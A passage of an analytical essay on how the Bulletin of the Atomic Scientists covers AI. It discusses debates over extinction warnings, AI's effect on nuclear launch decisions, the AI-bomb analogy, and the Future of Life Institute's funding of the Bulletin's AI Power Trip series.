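Goudarzi's own article of May 30, 2023, expressed much less alarm about the future. It appeared on the day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a 22-word statement. They called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

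Goudarzi (2023) asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. AI isn't a tsunami, she wrote, and if its makers are that frightened, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on." She also suggested that the people speaking loudest might not be giving the clearest account of what the technology can do. She quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from their own practices, including data theft, heavy energy use, spreading bias and polluting the information ecosystem.

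Goudarzi argued that executives who believe the warnings should stop building the technology, and that if they don't believe them, nobody else should either. But an executive may sincerely fear the technology and also think that a rival will build it regardless. Some of the signers weren't executives, including Hinton, who was an emeritus professor. Goudarzi also wrote that language models "aren't very good at innovating", which has become less accurate as the models have improved.

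A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review asked Mecklin about the article. The interviewer thought Goudarzi sounded sceptical and wondered whether the executives were so different from the Bulletin's founders, who had also helped build what they warned about. Mecklin said he saw no inconsistency. He said the article "merely noted" that AI was already causing significant problems and that some observers suspected the warnings were meant to distract from efforts to regulate them.

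That understates the article. The lines about the brakes and the loudest voices are Goudarzi's own, and she doesn't attribute them to any observer. The interviewer's comparison was also better than Mecklin acknowledged, because the Bulletin's history shows that people who build a dangerous technology can give honest warnings about it. But Altman and Hassabis were still running AI companies, whereas CJR described the Bulletin's founders as "conscience-stricken alumni" of the bomb project.

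Mecklin's claim about variety was better supported. He pointed to Bronson's Newsweek article, which came out in the same month as Goudarzi's and took nearly the opposite tone. He thought the warnings would be useful if they got governments to take the dangers seriously and start writing rules. He said that experts disagreed about whether superintelligence would ever arrive, and that the Science and Security Board had discussed those disagreements.

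Walter Scheirer's memo to Donald Trump, which the Bulletin filed under Disruptive Technologies, also put present harms first. The memo distinguishes real concerns from speculative ones, but that distinction is hard to apply. In September 2025 the Bulletin published an article by Ethan Beaty on how AI-generated misinformation hinders emergency services, and the article later won the Bulletin's Rieser Award. One of its examples was a fake audio clip that May, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, in which a Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. The clip was a present harm that, by Mecklin's account, also made nuclear war more likely.

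People outside the Bulletin were still having this argument in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. Three days later, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips criticised the many people on the left who dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips accepts that there is hype but wants unions and government regulators to confront the dangers.

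This is also the best answer to Bender. Her charge is about executives' motives for issuing warnings, but a self-interested warning can still be correct. Her charge gives readers a good reason to look for evidence from people with no financial stake in AI.

### Nuclear war without superintelligence

Slovic and Lin avoid most of this dispute. The danger they describe in their October 2026 essay requires neither superintelligence nor bad intent. The essay is under Nuclear Weapons, so readers who followed only the Disruptive Technologies heading would have missed it.

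The argument builds on the psychology of decisions. In *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, Quist summarises a paper in which Slovic and Lin described several ways leaders can go wrong. One is psychic numbing. People's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so a million deaths may not feel much worse than a thousand. Another is the prominence effect, in which someone facing a hard choice bases the decision on the consideration that is easiest to defend, such as national security, and gives the others little weight.

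In the 2026 essay, AI makes a mistaken nuclear launch more likely, as social media did in the earlier paper. The editors tagged the essay "sole authority", the term for the US president's power to order a nuclear launch alone, so one person's blind spots could decide whether the US launches.

Peter W. Singer seems to disagree with Slovic and Lin, though less than the headlines suggest. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers earlier in 2026, he wrote that AI "is not going to start a nuclear war anytime soon." Slovic and Lin worry about how AI affects the judgement of the people in charge, which is compatible with a human giving the order. The disagreement is probably over how much AI adds to a danger that existed before it. If it adds a lot, the usual remedy of keeping a human in control of the launch won't be enough, because the human is the one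 making the mistake.

Owen J. Daniels and Andrew Imbrie proposed a partial remedy in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists among its pieces about language models. They want governments to use costly signals, meaning commitments that would be hard to fake, so that rivals are less likely to misread their intentions on AI. This could reduce misunderstandings between governments, but it would help less when a leader has too much information and ten minutes to decide.

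There may already have been a close call. Four days before the essay appeared, Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology world was imagining doomsdays while ignoring a real one that had arisen between nuclear powers. Such an incident supports the claim that existing systems are dangerous enough, although a near miss also means that something stopped the escalation.

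Of the positions here, Slovic and Lin's is closest to the Bulletin's older view of disruptive technologies. In 2020 Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review that these technologies were a "threat multiplier" for nuclear weapons and climate change, which each took up about 40 percent of the Bulletin's attention. The Vatican meeting that Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin covered in July 2026 was also about what they called the "AI-nuke nexus".

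### Benefits, and the comparison with the bomb

Abi Olvera's "Don't panic: AI can strengthen democracy too" has one of the few hopeful headlines on the Bulletin's list of AI articles from around the 2024 US election, though the "too" implies that AI can also damage democracy. The Bulletin filed the article under both Artificial Intelligence and Disruptive Technologies.

Olvera's later magazine article is similarly balanced. It says, "No one is certain how AI might ultimately influence the world," and calls for more varied research into benefits as well as risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh is similarly uncertain but reaches a more anxious conclusion.

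One reply to Olvera is that AI could strengthen democracy in some ways and still harm it on balance. Someone has to pay for and build the helpful uses, while propagandists already have a motive to pursue the harmful ones. The section has published evidence for this, including Newport and Jankowicz's article on Russian attempts to corrupt chatbots.

Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero examined the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in "AI and the A-bomb: What the analogy captures and misses", which has the same two labels as Olvera's piece. The comparison is a natural one for the Bulletin, and Bronson had used it in Newsweek the year before. It is a useful reminder that scientists can warn governments about their own inventions and that rival governments can agree on limits.

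The nuclear comparison works less well as a guide to controlling AI. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for and count, while an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. In another memo to Trump, Ozan Ahmet Cetin recommended open-source development, in which developers let others use and modify their software. No government would share bomb designs that way, and an editor who took the comparison literally would have found it hard to justify publishing the memo.

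Another Bulletin article, available from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation as *Today's AI Threat*, objects to the comparison for a different reason. Equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The article suggests comparing AI instead with nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause. That harm would spread through the climate and food supply over months and years, so the damage could be partial and people would have chances to intervene. But this comparison assumes that AI will do its damage gradually, and experts disagree about that.

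### The AI Power Trip

The Bulletin comes closest to an editorial line when it writes about corporate power. In the section's part of the annual report, it wrote in its own name that large technology corporations "with enormous power and influence are permeating global governance structures." Its examples included AI-assisted surveillance and Elon Musk's DOGE team, which gained access to government databases holding personal information on millions of people. It added that elected leaders and citizens can still develop rules to protect democratic values.

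In October 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced The AI Power Trip, a year-long investigation of this concern. Its stated aim was to examine how the developers of AI "are gaining control" of government, information, energy, the defence industry and other areas. That wording assumes that they are gaining control. Investigative reporters often start from a hypothesis, and this one is plausible, but the project will be more convincing if some of its articles find that the companies have less power than expected.

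The project's June 2026 article on export controls partly does this. It is mainly about a government's power over Anthropic, and a company is not fully in charge if a government can try to block its products. But if export controls work as badly for AI models as they have for other software, governments have less power over the developers than the controls appear to give them.

Jeremy Hsu's article on the new visa fee appeared just below the announcement in the newsletter, which did not say whether it was part of the series. The fee is for H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. The experts Hsu consulted warned of severe consequences for AI innovation, and the newsletter quoted the view that it is "nearly impossible to overstate" how much American AI research owes to foreign talent. Here too, a government was making AI developers' work harder. The fee could still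 concentrate power in the industry if the richest companies can afford it but universities and small firms cannot.

The same newsletter promoted a video by Erik English in which Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described AI as the latest of many tools for predicting people's behavior. He said some people believe it can improve lives, while others may exploit it for profit. The video fits the project's interest in control over information, but the newsletter did not list it as part of the series either.

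### The Future of Life Institute's money

The Future of Life Institute's grant page, dated July 8, 2025, lists a recommended grant of $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in "politics, information control, and military systems". The Bulletin's announcement three months later included the same topics, plus energy.

The grant is large for the Bulletin, equal to about 11 percent of the nearly $2.8 million in cash and in-kind contributions it received in 2025. In the financial year that ended in June 2025, foundation grants made up 19 percent of the Bulletin's $3.5 million in revenue, or roughly $665,000. The institute's grant equals nearly half of that, and is more than the magazine earned that year. The Bulletin could survive without the grant, but would have good reason to want another.

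The funding may create a conflict of interest because the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it is paying the Bulletin to investigate. In a September 2025 statement, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. A second declaration, from March 2026, included a warning against "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", which is very close to the theme of The AI Power Trip. The institute also lists AI's effect on the distribution of power among its main areas of work.

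The two organisations had ties before the grant. Three of the institute's leaders, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark, wrote an article on "artificial escalation" that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists filed under Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risk. The article was online by January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors and spoke about AI as an existential risk at its November 2025 fundraiser. The annual report introduces him as a founding engineer of Skype and a board member without mentioning the institute, which it names elsewhere as one of the advocacy groups that helped publicise the Doomsday Clock.

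Besides Tallinn, the speakers included Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. The evening included both hopeful and gloomy predictions, and it raised more than $235,000.

The Bulletin has disclosed who pays for the series, naming the institute in its announcement and in its newsletter of April 20, 2026. Readers who find an article through a search engine also need to see the credit on the article itself, because the newsletter goes to subscribers. The Bulletin's website menu lists an Editorial Independence Policy. At nonprofit news organisations, such policies usually leave decisions about articles to the editors and stop donors from reviewing drafts. Even a strict policy would not remove the influence a donor has by choosing which subject to fund.

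On the evidence so far, the project follows the institute's interest in concentrated power but not its campaign for a ban. Neither the grant summary nor the Bulletin's announcement mentions superintelligence. The Bulletin was also interested in corporate power well before the grant, and published Yoshua Bengio's warnings about it in D'Agostino's 2023 interview. More than a year after the institute published the grant, the Bulletin ran Slovic and Lin's essay, with the claim in its headline that superintelligence isn't necessary for disaster.

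Goudarzi's record also makes it unlikely that the funder simply controls her coverage. Her 2023 article was sceptical of the industry's warnings, though her line about the brakes was close to what the institute wanted at the time. That March, the institute had organised an open letter, which she mentioned, that asked AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for six months.

If the money affects the coverage, the effect will be hard to see, because it will mostly be in the articles that editors never commission. The institute is trying to influence how governments treat AI, and so are other campaign groups with wealthy donors. A project about who is gaining power over AI policy could reasonably investigate these groups as well as the companies, but the grant is for articles about AI developers.
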